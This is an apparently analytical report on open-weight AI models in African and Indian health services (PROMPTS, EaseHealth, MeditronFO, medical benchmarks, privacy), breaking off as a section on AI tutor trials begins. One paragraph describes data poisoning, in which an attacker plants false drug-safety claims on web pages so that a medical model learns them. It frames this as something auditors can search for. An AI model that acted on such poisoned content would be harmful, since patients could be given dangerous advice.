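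Less urgent questions go to the language model, which in 2025 answered about 70% of everything the service received. When the model can't answer confidently, a person does. After each reply, the service sends the message "Have we answered your question?" An earlier version transferred mothers who replied "no" to the helpdesk, according to Jacaranda Health's *How Our Messages Remain Equitable and Relevant for Mums at Scale*.

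Sorting the messages is harder than these rules suggest. Veronica Kavindu, from Makueni County, had headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps late in her second pregnancy. According to IDRC's *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence*, PROMPTS advised her to drink more water, raise her legs and visit a health centre if she started bleeding. Someone from PROMPTS also phoned to ask about her progress. IDRC, a Canadian funder of the service, presents this as a success, but headaches and swelling can also be early signs of pre-eclampsia, and ruling that out requires a blood-pressure reading.

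Jay Patel, Jacaranda's director of technology, told the Rockefeller Foundation, another funder, that the software classifies questions by type and urgency with 90–93% accuracy. This overall rate doesn't show what share of urgent messages the software catches, which is the figure that matters. If 7% of messages are urgent, a program that marked every message as routine would be 93% accurate about urgency and would miss every emergency. The software now flags about 1,050 messages a day. If it missed one urgent message for every 20 it caught, about 50 women a day would wait in the ordinary queue or get an automatic reply. The follow-up question would catch some of them, but a woman whom the reply has wrongly reassured may well answer "yes".

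Sending more messages to nurses would be safer, but the nurses have little time to spare. When PROMPTS received 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day, about 30% went to roughly a dozen nurses. That is 250 to 300 a day for each nurse, and more when any of them had a day off. Jacaranda now employs 18 nurses. In 2024 it noticed that a few mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months, and found that they were resending the same question because the helpdesk was slow. It retrained the model to cover more topics, and response times fell. Because of these repeats, the daily count of questions is only a rough guide to how many women the service helps.

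### How Jacaranda adapted Llama

The older software detected the topic of a message, such as headache or bleeding, and sent the one pre-written reply for that topic. A woman who asked whether her malaria tablets could be causing her headache would presumably have received the same reply as anyone else with a headache.

Meta's open-weight Llama 2 wasn't much use in Swahili, so in 2023 Jacaranda Health took the version with 7 billion parameters and continued its general training in Swahili. It then used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which takes relatively little computing power, to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, according to its *Model Card for UlizaLlama*.

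LoRA keeps the model's large tables of weights fixed and learns a small correction to each. Suppose one table, *W*, has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all 16 million numbers in it. LoRA can instead learn a table *B* of 4,000 by 8 and a table *A* of 8 by 4,000, and use *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The product *BA* is the same size as *W*, but *B* and *A* together contain only 64,000 numbers, 0.4% as many. Training therefore needs much less memory, which helps a charity with a small computing budget. After training, Jacaranda added the corrections to the main weights so that other people could run the result as an ordinary model.

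Jacaranda named this model UlizaLlama (*uliza* is Swahili for "ask") and released its weights, about 14 GB of files. In July 2024, Jacaranda Health's *Jacaranda launches open source LLM in five African languages* announced a version that also covered Hausa, Yoruba, Xhosa and Zulu. "Open-weight" is more accurate than "open source", because the licence on the original UlizaLlama forbids commercial use and the charity's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed no public datasets.

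Jacaranda went on to answer mothers' questions with a later model, UlizaMama, which it built on Llama 3. *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings*, a machine-learning workshop paper, reports that UlizaMama served over 12,000 queries a day in Kenya. The paper's abstract describes how to build and run such a model but doesn't mention releasing UlizaMama's weights. AWS reports that Jacaranda trained its Llama 3 model on more than a million health questions and answers. Another charity that downloads UlizaLlama gets a model that can handle Swahili but lacks most of what Jacaranda has since learned from its users, though there are good reasons to keep mothers' conversations private.

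Other charities that benefit from open weights also keep their own versions closed. HelpMum, in Nigeria, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to answer questions about pregnancy and vaccination. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting models as proprietary.

### Did PROMPTS need an open model?

PROMPTS is probably the best-known case of a charity using open weights to serve people whom AI companies had neglected. In 2023 it was a strong argument for open weights, because few models of any kind were good at Swahili. The argument is weaker now, because the closed models in the Rwandan study wrote good answers in Kinyarwanda, which has far fewer speakers than Swahili, without special training by the researchers.

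Cost isn't a strong argument for an open model either. At the Rwandan study's price of $0.0044 per answer, 15,000 answers a day from a closed model would cost about $24,000 a year. PROMPTS costs about $2.50 per mother and has an estimated 700,000 users a year, for a total of roughly $1.75 million. Text messages, enrolment and staff must account for nearly all of that, so choosing an open model over a closed one would barely change the total.

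Control is a better argument for open weights. With its own copy of the weights, Jacaranda decides when the model changes and can retrain it when it finds a gap, as it did in 2024. Some closed services also let customers fine-tune a model, but customers can't take the result elsewhere. Jacaranda has already switched once, from Meta's open-weight models to Google's Gemma family. Its 2026 entry for a competition, MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, describes the system as "Gemma-based". The collection of questions and answers presumably made the switch practical, and it would be just as useful for adapting a closed model.

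### Checking the answers

The Rwandan researchers concluded that a national service would need automated checks. Jacaranda has built an "automated auditor" for UlizaMama that continually assesses the quality of the model's replies while the service is running. Nurses also audit replies. The auditor's usefulness depends on how often its ratings match an experienced nurse's, especially on the rare reply that could hurt someone. If the auditor is itself a language model, it may overlook the same mistakes as the model it checks.

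Some failures are unrelated to the quality of the answers. In Ghana, the system's response time rose from under 2 seconds to as much as 45 seconds over one month, though the usual monitors showed nothing offline. Williams reports that about 5% of the 27,000 Ghanaian mothers on PROMPTS had no recorded pregnancy status, and the software kept trying to process their incomplete records, which gave the servers up to twice as much work as they could handle. Jacaranda noticed the slowdown because it tracks a "Health Score" that combines simple measures, such as how many texts arrive and how long data take to pass between the messaging system, the model and the helpdesk.

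### The trial came before the language model

The best evidence on PROMPTS is a cluster-randomised trial reported in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, some of whom worked for Jacaranda, randomly assigned 40 health facilities in eight Kenyan counties either to offer PROMPTS or to carry on as usual. They recruited 6,139 pregnant women at these facilities and interviewed them by phone late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth. At the facilities that offered PROMPTS, 85% of women reported receiving pregnancy advice by text, compared with 9% at the others.

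The researchers grouped the outcomes into six domains and combined the measures in each into one index. These are the intent-to-treat effects:

| Domain | Effect in SD (95% interval) | One of the results behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) | Women could name 0.24 more signs of labour, up from 1.8 |
| Birth preparedness | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | Women made 0.13 more preparations, up from 1.3 |
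| Routine care seeking | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) | 7.4 percentage points more women had the recommended postnatal visits, up from 41% |
| Care seeking for danger signs | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.08) | 2.1 points more women sought care for their own danger signs after birth, up from 14% |
| Newborn care | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.12) | 5.2 points more mothers often sang or talked to their baby, up from 82% |
| Content of postpartum care | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | About 6 points more mothers had a physical examination, up from 54% |

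These effects are small: a gain of 0.08 SD would move a woman from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile. The effect on women who used PROMPTS was probably about a third larger, since not everyone took up the offer. Small effects can still be worthwhile when a service is cheap and reaches millions of people, and a rise from 41% to 48% in the share of women who complete their postnatal visits is useful.

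The effect was weakest on seeking care for danger signs, which is one of the main purposes of the service. The trial was too small to detect effects on health, and it relied on what women reported. A mother who has received texts telling her to sing to her baby may be more likely to say she does. The results depend partly on adjusting for differences between the women and between the facilities. Without that adjustment, and after correcting for testing six domains, only the effects on knowledge and newborn care were clearly distinguishable from chance.

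The researchers enrolled women in the trial from November 2021 and finished the interviews in August 2022, before Jacaranda made its first Swahili language model in October 2023. In mid-2024 the news site Context reported that PROMPTS was still sending pre-written replies, with UlizaLlama due to join the service by the end of June. The trial therefore tested reminders, the older sorting software and the helpdesk. It is evidence that a text service supported by nurses modestly improves what women know and do, but it can't show whether a language model makes that service better or worse.

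The language model doesn't seem to have reduced the nurses' share of the work, so any benefit would have to come from better answers. About 86% of messages got an automatic reply at the time of the trial, compared with 70% in 2025, though Jacaranda may have counted the two differently.

Jacaranda could test this quite easily by randomly assigning new users to get either the pre-written replies or replies from the language model. By the standard sample-size formula, the test would need about 20,000 women to detect a rise from 48% to 50% in the share who complete their postnatal visits, and PROMPTS gains that many users in under two weeks.

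### The charity's own figures

Some of Jacaranda's own figures are higher than the trial's. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, mothers on PROMPTS are 20% more likely to complete four or more prenatal visits and 1.85 times as likely to take up family planning after the birth. In the trial, the share of women with at least four prenatal visits rose by 3.1 percentage points from 78%, a relative increase of about 4%. The 20% may come from comparing users with non-users, which could exaggerate the effect. The charity's figure for postnatal care, an 18% increase in women with two or more visits, matches the trial.

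The cost figures differ too, from Jacaranda's estimate of 74 cents per woman in the trial article to a more recent figure of $2.50. The 74-cent estimate doesn't explicitly include nurses' pay, which may explain part of the gap.

PROMPTS mostly serves women who use public clinics, and only 27% of those in the trial could easily find 2,000 shillings for treatment. It could therefore plausibly narrow the gap between poorer and richer populations. Its effect on gaps among Kenyan women is less clear, because the trial included only women who had come to a clinic and had access to a phone, and 95% of them could read English or Swahili without difficulty. Women without these advantages probably need help more. Jacaranda is piloting voice features for women who can't read well.

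The results may not carry over to other countries either. In the trial's comparison group, 98% of women gave birth in a health facility. Smisha Agarwal, a digital health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such services work best where the health system already functions. Jacaranda launched PROMPTS in Kano, Nigeria, in March 2026, with an initial target of 25,000 mothers, according to its local partner, eHealth Africa (2026).

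### EaseHealth: a model that runs on the phone

PROMPTS needs a mobile signal to reach its servers, but EaseHealth, an Android app for health workers in rural Uganda, works offline. Its developer, Crane AI Labs, fine-tuned MedGemma 4B, Google's open-weight medical model with 4 billion parameters, and put it on the phone along with a speech-recognition model. The app uses Uganda's national guidelines to list warning signs and suggest checks, and it gives a confidence score with each assessment. Crane left out dosing advice for safety.

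This on-device system is a clearer case for openness than PROMPTS, because a model that stays on its owner's servers can't work offline. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a similar system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar.

Crane tested EaseHealth at 15 health facilities in Luweero District. According to Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda*, 268 health workers agreed to take part and together recorded "87+" assessments in five days. That is little more than one per facility per day. Even if each assessment came from a different worker, about two-thirds of the workers recorded none.

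The test showed that the app can run in a working clinic and that some staff will use it. It could not show a benefit, because it had no comparison group and did not measure whether patients did better. Crane plans to validate the app's clinical accuracy later. Google also reports that better prompts and filters cut hallucinations (false statements by the model) by 62%, but does not give the starting rate. If the rate fell from 50% to 19%, the app would still be dangerous, though a fall from 5% to 1.9% might be tolerable.

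Google's account describes a four-hour delivery in which the app flagged a risk of eclampsia, the seizures that can follow pre-eclampsia. The midwife checked, ruled it out and delivered the baby safely. She handled the warning well, but it was a false alarm, so the case isn't evidence that the app improved the outcome. A few false alarms are acceptable for catching a real case, but only a larger study could measure how many occur for each real case caught.

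The main obstacle was memory. At the usual two bytes each, the model's four billion weights take up 8 GB, which is all the memory of the Samsung A16 phones that Crane used. Crane therefore quantised the model, which means storing each weight less precisely. The model needs 4 GB at one byte per weight and 2 GB at half a byte. Android, the speech model and the calculations also need memory, so even the 2 GB version is a tight fit on a phone with 4 GB. On the A16, the model took 40 seconds to respond once it had loaded.

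Most of the health workers' own phones had too little memory to run the app. Crane is trying to shrink the model further and is looking at newer Gemma models that might fit on 4 GB phones. Heavier compression can make answers worse, so Crane would have to test the smaller model again. Until it succeeds, someone has to buy phones for the clinics, or the app will mainly help workers who can already afford better phones.

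### Aarogya Setu 2.0: a government adopts an open model

India's National Health Authority launched Aarogya Setu 2.0 on 29 June 2026. The original app was part of the country's response to COVID-19, and the new one brings together people's health records and government health services. According to Google's *Bringing AI to India's digital health infrastructure* (2026), the app uses Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, to process health records, a much narrower job than giving advice. Gemma 4 and a set of Google software tools identify the type of record, such as a laboratory report, and extract test names, methods and results from text or images. The tools then apply fixed rules to convert this information into FHIR, a standard format that lets different hospitals exchange records.

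Google has released the tools for free, so other developers can reuse them. It didn't say in its announcement whether Gemma 4 runs on the government's own machines.

The launch shows that a national health agency was willing to adopt an open-weight model, but not that patients benefit. The announcement gives no error rates or health outcomes. Errors matter even in this clerical work. If the model reads a haemoglobin level of 7.2 as 12.7, the fixed rules may accept the wrong value because both are possible, and a doctor at the next hospital may overlook severe anaemia. A useful evaluation would compare the extracted values with the original reports and give separate error rates for large hospital chains and small-town laboratories, whose printouts are probably harder to read.

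## How good are open medical models, and what can outsiders check?

PROMPTS and EaseHealth run on open-weight models, so their developers could adapt the models but couldn't see what Meta or Google had trained them on. MeditronFO (FO stands for "fully open"), a family of six medical models from the Swiss university EPFL, largely removes that limit. Its developers published the medical training data and code along with the weights, and built five of the six models on fully open base models. The paper *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) uses the family to measure how much quality is lost by making a model fully open. The developers don't intend the models for clinical use, and the paper has no evidence about patients.

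### How the team built MeditronFO

1. The team combined seven public sets of medical questions. Most are exam questions or questions from patients, and one set, AfriMed-QA, covers African settings.
2. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote new questions in the same style. It also wrote about ten multiple-choice questions from each of 14,192 clinical guidelines, and new patient cases modelled on ones that clinicians had designed to trip up AI models.
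3. The same model answered each multiple-choice question up to eight times. If any answer matched the known result, the team kept the question with that answer. About 8% of questions failed and were out. Open-ended questions have no single right answer, so they skipped this filter.
4. Software looked for passages that overlapped with the tests the team planned to use, and removed 4,197 of 600,361 examples. Nearly all came from the public question sets.
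5. The team fine-tuned six models on the remaining 533,888 examples. The largest, Apertus-70B, took 64 chips about three hours.

Before step 2, four clinicians rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b. One draft included an instruction to avoid "outdated" treatments, which the clinicians narrowed because it might backfire in poorer settings, presumably where an older medicine is the only one in stock.

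The filter in step 3 is weaker than it sounds, because eight random guesses at a five-option question would include the right answer 83% of the time. It mostly removed questions where gpt-oss-120b gave the same answer every time and that answer differed from the known result. For the new questions, gpt-oss-120b also produced the known result, so a match shows that the model is consistent, not that the answer is medically sound. OpenAI keeps that model's training data secret, so even MeditronFO depends on a step that outsiders cannot fully check, though anyone can read the answers that step produced.

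### What full openness costs in quality

The main comparison is with MedGemma-27B, an open-weight medical model from Google that is a larger relative of the one in EaseHealth. Google built it on a general model, Gemma-3-27B. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also put Gemma-3-27B through their own fine-tuning, which helps to separate the effect of the base model from the effect of the medical training. All figures are percentages:

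| Model | Four multiple-choice tests | HealthBench | HealthBench, adjusted for length | Average of five tests | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B (fully open base) | 50.6 | 39.4 | 35.7 | 48.35 | 63.4 |
| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | 55.9 | 49.3 | 40.3 | 54.56 | 42.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B (open-weight base) | 58.7 | 55.4 | 47.3 | 58.02 | 74.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO | 59.3 | 56.2 | 45.9 | 58.65 | 54.7 |
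| MedGemma-27B | 66.0 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 63.75 | 73.4 |

The five-test average uses the unadjusted HealthBench score. On that average, fine-tuning closed 40% of the gap between Apertus and MedGemma:

(54.56 − 48.35) / (63.75 − 48.35) = 6.21 / 15.40 ≈ 0.40

MedGemma still scores 9.2 points above the Apertus version of MeditronFO. The Gemma-based version of MeditronFO scores 4.1 points above the Apertus version, which is roughly the benefit of starting from Gemma. MedGemma scores another 5.1 points above that, roughly the benefit of Google's medical training. So even if a fully open base model caught up with Gemma, more than half of the gap would remain. Even plain Gemma-3-27B, with no medical fine-tuning and well under half the parameters, beats the best fully open medical model.

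HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, is closer to real use than an exam. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote the criteria for a good reply, such as telling a patient with certain symptoms to go to hospital. A language model checks each reply against the criteria. Longer replies tend to meet more of them, so OpenAI's software includes an adjustment that takes off 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies. Fine-tuning lengthened Apertus's average reply from 3,250 to 5,061 characters, and the adjustment cuts its gain from 10.0 points to 4.6. Using the adjusted scores in the five-test average lowers the share of the gap closed from 40% to about 35%. Two of the six models, EuroLLM-22B and Gemma-3-27B, had lower adjusted scores after fine-tuning.

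The fine-tuned models also got worse at following instructions. IFEval, the usual test, has 541 requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Apertus-70B fell from 63.4% to 42.9% and the smaller Apertus-8B from 70.1% to 38.6%. This would matter in a tool like AI Consult, which needs a colour, a reason and a suggested action in a fixed form every time. Medical training doesn't have to cause such a large drop, since MedGemma scored only about one point below its own base model. When Qwen3.8 wrote the training answers instead of gpt-oss-120b, Apertus-70B scored slightly higher (49.7%), so part of the loss seems to come from gpt-oss-120b's style of answering.

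### What an auditor can find in the training data

An auditor who has the training data as well as the weights can look for the source of a particular answer, and can notice gaps before anyone asks the model a question. Of the 14,192 guidelines in MeditronFO's training data, 7,216 came from the website Drugs.com and 223 from the World Health Organization. No national source on the list is from Africa, Asia or Latin America. A health ministry in Malawi could quickly see this, add its own treatment guidelines and run the fine-tuning again. It couldn't do the same check on MedGemma, because Google describes the training data only as a mix of public and private datasets with patients' identities removed.

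Openness also exposes mistakes that developers would otherwise keep private. One clinician read 60 items from an earlier version of the training data and rejected ten of them (16.7%, interval 9% to 28%). The most common fault was an ambiguous question, but six items had factual errors and four made unsafe recommendations. The team then changed the pipeline to regenerate answers that had been cut short and drop questions that failed the filter.

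No clinician has repeated the audit on the final version. Instead, two language models checked a sample and flagged 9.7% and 12.2% of it, equivalent to at least 50,000 examples in the full dataset. These checks are unreliable, since each model found only three of the six factual errors in the 60 items the clinician had audited. Gemini 3.6 Flash flagged 26 of those 60 items (43%), compared with 12.2% of the final sample, which suggests that the data improved, although the two samples contain different mixes of questions.

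Another worry is data poisoning, in which someone plants false statements where a developer is likely to collect training data, and the model learns them. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper by Alber and colleagues, which found that medical language models are vulnerable to this. Suppose an attacker altered a few web pages to call a dangerous combination of two medicines safe. A general exam would probably miss the error. An auditor with the training data could search it for every mention of the two medicines, while one with only the weights would have to think to ask about that combination.

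Even with the data, this kind of search is hard. At one minute per example, reading MeditronFO's medical data would take a person about 8,900 hours, more than four working years, and the general text used to train the base models is far larger. Many publishers' licences prevented the team from sharing the guidelines, so it released the questions, the list of sources and the code that collected the pages. The pages may have changed by the time an auditor runs that code. Retraining can't prove that the published weights came from the published data either, because results vary between runs of the same recipe. Two runs on Apertus-70B averaged 55.9% and 55.2% on the multiple-choice tests. A public list of sources also shows attackers which websites to target, but auditors probably gain more from it, since attackers can already guess that developers collect popular medical sites.

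### How close open models are to closed ones

Closed models are ahead on HealthBench, though it's hard to say by how much. LLMReference's *HealthBench*, a page that tracks published scores, lists a preview of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 at 57.0% after length adjustment in June 2026, compared with 48.1% for MedGemma-27B and 40.3% for Apertus-70B-MeditronFO. But these scores came from different grader models. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues advise against comparing their scores with published ones, because their grader gave gpt-oss-120b 59.9% and OpenAI's gave it 53.0%. If their grader raised MedGemma's score by a similar amount, the true gap is wider than nine points.

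Developers of closed models now also report scores on a separate test, HealthBench Professional. The software company Vellum gives length-adjusted scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra score dates from the model's launch on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company revised Astra's HealthBench values on 22 September because it had misconfigured the tests. Outsiders can rerun a public test on a closed model through its paid service, but they mostly rely on the owner to notice such errors.

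*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical tests under one set of rules and calculated how often each beat the others. On the 19 tests with checkable answers, closed models took the top five places, led by Gemini 3 Pro with a win rate of 0.66. The best open-weight model, GLM 4.7, was close behind at 0.62. On open-ended tests, the open-weight medical model Baichuan M3 came third, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All these closed models now have successors, so the results reflect 2025 and early 2026 more than today.

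Fully open models did less well. Olmo 3 7B had a win rate of 0.36, while models in its size class averaged 0.46 and those in the class below averaged 0.37. Most closed models also needed far fewer tokens to reach an answer, up to five times fewer, so a hospital running an open model on its own chips would get slower replies or pay more for hardware.

The other limitation is size. Warner and colleagues ran open models on up to eight high-end data-centre chips, which rural clinics don't have. Models small enough for a phone or laptop are much weaker on average, and compressing them to save memory can weaken them further. Storing each weight in one byte (8-bit) did not lower scores, but using half a byte (4-bit) consistently did. That is a problem for projects like EaseHealth that are trying to fit a model onto cheaper phones.

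Still, small models have become surprisingly good. In *MedGemma on HealthBench*, Luginbuhl (2026) ran MedGemma 1.5 4B, a newer version of the model in EaseHealth, on a laptop with no internet connection. It scored 45%, compared with published scores of 32% for GPT-4o, the closed model that Penda's clinics used, and 60% for OpenAI's o3. The comparison is rough because Luginbuhl used a cheaper grader and the scores aren't adjusted for length. Grading the whole evaluation cost $39, so almost any university could afford to check a model this way.

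Luginbuhl also found two weaknesses that an overall score wouldn't show. MedGemma did worst on conversations about global health (36%). When a conversation left out information the model needed, MedGemma met only 7% of the criteria for asking about it. That may be tolerable in a clinic with a doctor, but a community health worker who doesn't know which details matter needs a tool that asks for them.

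### Local cases in Kenya

Most tests of medical models come from rich countries, so a model that scores well on them may still do poorly in a Kenyan clinic. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* compares three closed models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3) and two open-weight ones (DeepSeek R1 and MedGemma) with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. Panels of doctors rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

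| What the doctors rated | Kenyan clinicians | Lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| Leaving out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Little possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |
| Leaving out irrelevant material | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |

Even the lowest-rated model scored more than a point higher than the clinicians on the first three. o3 scored highest on most criteria, but the five models' uncertainty ranges broadly overlapped, so the study gives little reason to prefer a closed model. In the similar Rwandan study, Rutunda and colleagues had found that the two open-weight models scored lower than the three closed ones, but one of the open-weight models was the much older Meditron-70B.

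A clinician's answer cost $3.35, and a model's cost one or two cents. As in Rwanda, the clinicians lost marks mostly for leaving things out, possibly because they wrote short answers. No patient acted on any of the advice.

For this comparison, the researchers submitted cases and rated the responses. They needed clinicians who know Kenyan practice, but not weights or training data, so the method works equally well on a closed model until its owner changes it. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from the Nairobi company Qhala and the Kenya Medical Association, describes a way to build another benchmark of this kind. An open test may matter as much here as an open model, because any developer can use a published set of Kenyan cases to find out how well its model handles them.

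### Twelve languages

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how well models handle languages with little text online, which the Kenyan cases don't show. It uses GlobMed, a collection of medical questions in 12 languages. Eight of these, including English and Chinese, are widely used in AI training, while Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu are not. The team tested 12 closed and 44 open-weight models, giving every instruction in the language of the question. The closed models averaged between 55% and 77% across the languages, and the open-weight models between about 20% and 75%.

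| Model | Kind | Average accuracy across 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 77.3% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | Closed | 76.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 74.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | Open-weight | 64.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | Open-weight | 42.0% |
| MedGemma-4B, fine-tuned on GlobMed | Weights not released | 57.3% |

The best open-weight models score two or three points below the best closed ones. The gap is much larger between models that need a data centre and the one that fits on a phone.

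Nearly all 56 models did worse in the four African languages than in each question's original language. The differences were statistically significant, but with so many questions even a small gap would be. Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu were hard for every model. Translation may account for some of the gap. Anthropic's Claude models translated the questions and bilingual medical experts checked a sample, so a clumsy Wolof translation, for example, could make a question harder for any reader.

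Medical training did not always improve a model. MedGemma-27B scored six points higher than the general model it was built on, but some open medical models scored over 20 points lower than theirs. Warner and colleagues found that medical models usually outperformed their general counterparts, but they had excluded older models as outdated. A ministry that picks a model because its name includes "Med" or "Bio" could easily get one that performs worse than a free general model.

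The fine-tuning results are the best evidence in this section for open weights. Yang and colleagues trained small open-weight models further on GlobMed, which raised average accuracy by over 40% and more than tripled it in the four African languages. Accuracy can only triple if it starts below about a third, so the original models were close to useless in these languages. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with this kind of question, because the training and test questions came from the same family of datasets and the same translation process. But familiarity is unlikely to explain all of such a large improvement, and a team could not have achieved it without a model it was free to retrain.

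The team can't release the model's weights because part of the training data came from MedNLI, a dataset with privacy restrictions. The team has published the rest of GlobMed, and another group with enough chips could train its own version. MeditronFO avoided this problem by using only invented patients.

### Does running a model locally protect patients?

Privacy is one of the most common arguments for open medical models. In *MedGemma*, Google's announcement of two of its models, Golden and Pilgrim (2025) claim that a hospital can run them on its own hardware, which addresses privacy concerns, and that the weights are frozen and "will not change unexpectedly over time". Both claims are true but limited.

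A hospital that runs a model locally doesn't have to send patients' notes to an AI company. That removes one privacy risk, and in some places the law or the hospital's own rules may allow no other arrangement. Providers that do send notes to a company can first remove names and other identifiers, as Penda did before sending its notes to OpenAI, but a detailed history can still identify someone in a small town.

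Other risks to privacy remain or grow. The hospital now has a server that holds patients' details and a log of questions about them, and its own staff have to control who can log in, install security updates and protect the backups. A teaching hospital may do this as well as an AI company's specialists, but a clinic with no technician probably won't, and a phone with a model on it can be stolen. Golden and Pilgrim also list Google's cloud among the places to run MedGemma, but a hospital that chose this would be sending notes to an outside company.

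The argument about stability is stronger, because closed models do change. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it launched. In *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, published on 16 November 2026, the company announced better clinical answers in its hospital service. The answers may well be better, but a hospital that had tested the service in October would need to test it again. Some owners let customers stay on a specific version for a limited time, which the owner sets.

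A model's behaviour can still vary when its weights are frozen. Most systems pick words with some randomness, and the same weights can give different answers after compression or under new instructions. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues saw small differences between runs because of how their software grouped requests. The hospital at least controls these changes, and it can run an old version beside a new one to compare them.

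A more serious problem is that medicine changes after a model is trained. If a country replaces its first-line malaria treatment, a model that isn't updated will go on recommending the old one. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software finds the relevant pages of a current guideline and gives them to the model with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of this approach and found that only six dealt with low-resource settings. Most of the search tools it covered were trained mainly on English, so they may miss the right page of a guideline in another language. Somebody also has to replace the stored guideline when a new version comes out.

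An installed model's faults also remain, such as MedGemma 1.5 4B's failure to ask for missing information, until someone finds a better version, tests it on local cases and installs it everywhere. Google's announcement says that developers must validate and adapt the models for each use, and that the models' outputs are not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment.

Monitoring is partly the hospital's job whether its model is open or closed. OpenAI was unlikely to notice that GPT-4o was misjudging blood oxygen at Nairobi's altitude, and Kenyan doctors found the error. But the owner of a closed model can spot faults that recur across thousands of customers, while a hospital running a local model sees only its own cases. Rutunda and colleagues paid their raters $9.17 per question. At that rate, having doctors review 100 answers a week would cost about $48,000 a year, three times what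 GPT-4o would cost for all of Penda's visits.

A ministry could make these duties affordable by taking them on once for hundreds of clinics. The clinics would then send their notes to a central server, and patients would have to trust the ministry, rather than an AI company, with their records. In some countries patients would easily choose the ministry, but a patient with HIV in a country that prosecutes gay men might prefer the company.

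## Do AI tutors raise learning where teachers are scarce?

In schools, as in clinics, the best-known trials in poor countries tested closed models. There are still few such trials. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) had found 52 papers measuring the effects of AI in education by November 2026, up from 20 in March, and still describes the evidence as sparse. Three trials in West Africa come closest to testing AI tutors where teachers are scarce. In all three, held in Sierra Leone (2025), Nigeria (2024) and Ghana (2023), pupils with an AI tutor outscored pupils without one. But adults ran or supervised the sessions, so none of the trials tested AI as a substitute for a missing teacher.

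### Sierra Leone: Gemini in half of the maths lessons

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a cluster-randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. Fab AI, an education-technology organisation, led the evaluation. Within each school and grade, the researchers assigned about half the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini app that asks questions and gives hints instead of answers.

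The trial ran from 6 October to 5 December 2025, with eight weeks of lessons in each classroom. Pupils had four maths periods a week and used Gemini in two of them, for a total of 12 hours. The app ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and then on Gemini 3.0 Pro, both closed models.

Teachers had a day's training and then designed the lessons themselves, in four steps:

1. The teacher introduced the topic and checked what pupils already knew.
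2. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, starting from a prompt the teacher had written. One typed while the other took notes and helped to think, and they swapped roles in the next lesson.
3. The class discussed what it had learned.
4. The teacher summed up the main points.

Teachers in the comparison classrooms had the same training, and many taught both kinds of class. Each school also had a field monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical problems.

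An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered topics from the trial weeks, and the rest were broader. The firm put the first and last tests on one scale that adjusts for each question's difficulty.

The intent-to-treat effect was 0.258 standard deviations (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 48 classrooms, and the true effect could be close to zero or nearly half a standard deviation.

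The evidence is also slightly weaker than this result suggests. Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, an analysis plan that the evaluators completed before they saw the final scores, named two main estimates and committed them to interpreting both together. The first, 0.258 SD, covers the 1,423 pupils who took both tests and adjusts for their starting scores. The second, 0.216 SD, covers all 1,637 pupils who took the final test, makes no adjustment, and appears only in the report's appendix. Its interval, from about −0.05 to 0.48, includes zero, while the first estimate's does not. The adjusted estimate is probably the better one, since the Gemini classes had started a little behind.

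### What the hours of use mean

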